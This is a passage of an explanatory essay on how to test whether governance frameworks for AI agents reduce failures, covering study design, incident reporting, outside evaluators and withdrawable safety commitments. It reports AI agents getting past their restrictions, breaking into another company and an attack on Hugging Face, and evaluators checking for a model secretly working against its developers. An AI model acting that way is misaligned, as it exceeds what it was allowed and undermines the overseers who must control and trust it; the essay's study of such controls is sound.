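There appears to be no published controlled study of a governance framework for AI agents in actual use, and no before-and-after study that gives failure rates for both periods. Benchmarks have tested individual controls, such as rules that block a payment, and OpenAI has replayed some of its own failures. Neither measures whether an organisation with named owners, expiry dates, reviews and reporting rules has fewer failures than a similar one without them.

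Such a study would be feasible for common errors. Suppose invoice agents make one wrong payment in 1,000 and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a framework that halves this rate. At the usual 5% significance threshold, they would need about 47,000 invoices from companies with the framework and another 47,000 from companies without it. Five companies in each group would process that many in a year. In practice the study would need more companies, because errors within one company tend to have a common cause. The researchers could also use the Norwegian design and have all the companies adopt the framework on different, randomly chosen dates.

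Rare disasters are much harder to study. If each company has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its agent to a thief, a study would need to follow about 4,700 companies in each group for a year to detect a halving of that risk. Researchers would have to use substitutes, such as planting false invoices and counting how many get through, or comparing near misses. These substitutes are useful only if the controls that stop a planted fraud also stop a real one.

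Companies' incident figures can't establish whether formal frameworks prevent failures. A company that installs better monitoring will find more incidents, so its record may get worse even as its agents get safer. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

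Better evidence may come from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo will examine whether the safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developers. Their reports could establish whether particular safeguards work, but showing that the framework as a whole reduces failures would still require something to compare it with.

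### Rules that exist only on paper

A general criticism of formal frameworks is that people comply with the form and ignore the purpose, as the Ontario hospitals illustrate. The finance manager's approval screen could have a box marked "supplier phoned". After 50 calls that all found genuine accounts, a busy clerk may start ticking the box without calling. If the finance manager trusted the box and relaxed other checks, the company would be worse off than without it. A framework also takes time, which managers may spend on documents that nobody uses.

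Companies can reduce this risk by checking results instead of forms. Telephone records would show whether the clerk made the call, and a planted false account would show whether the call worked. OpenAI could test its 30-minute rule by raising a realistic alert at 3 a.m. and timing how long staff take to pause a test. Such drills also take effort, and staff may learn to recognise them. But a control that nobody can test this way probably doesn't deserve much trust, even if it is well documented.

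Keeping the framework short also helps. The surgical checklist fits on one page, and the Norwegian team got its results with a version of it. A clerk is more likely to follow five rules about bank accounts than a 60-page policy on responsible AI.

### Rules fixed too early

Another criticism is that agents change too quickly for anyone to write good rules about them. The experience with the long-running model supports this, since safeguards that judged one action at a time were not enough to contain it. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A law that required only the approval of each action would have locked in the weaker method and might have given companies a false sense of security.

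But not every rule depends on predicting what an agent will do. Following the rule "pause the test unless you can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false" did not require anyone at OpenAI to foresee that agents would build a message board. Rules about who decides, how quickly and on what evidence should last longer than rules about particular techniques. The invoice company could keep the rule "confirm every new bank account with the supplier through an independent channel" for years, even if it replaced the software enforcing that rule several times.

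Waiting is also risky. OpenAI wrote its new escalation rules after its agents had broken into another company. A provisional rule with a review date would have given staff something to follow in June, and they could have corrected it later. OpenAI did make this kind of correction to the new safeguards for the long-running model, which were deliberately cautious at first and which it has since adjusted to interrupt users less often.

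### Promises that a company can withdraw

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change gives critics of voluntary frameworks a clear example, because Anthropic removed the commitment before anyone could see whether it would hold under pressure.

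There is a serious argument for the change. A pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful companies carry on, and it could leave them in the lead. The revised policy also requires public roadmaps and risk reports, which outsiders can examine. And a company that can never revise its commitments has a reason to make only vague ones. Still, a promise to pause matters most when companies are competing, and one that lapses when rivals are close protects the public only when the company would lose relatively little by keeping it.

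Companies sometimes pause their models even when no law requires it. OpenAI paused its long-running model, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Both pauses came after the models had got past their restrictions, so they are evidence that a company will respond to a failure, but not that it will give up an advantage to prevent one.

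Outside pressure can make a commitment harder to withdraw. A customer can write it into a contract, an insurer can make cover depend on it, and a legislature can turn it into law. The invoice company could promise its suppliers in writing to confirm every change of bank account by phone, and a supplier that lost money because nobody called would have a claim. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting of incidents. KBC quotes Kwon as saying that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary actions, and that the law would set clear expectations.

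Legal duties are not permanent either, as the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules shows.
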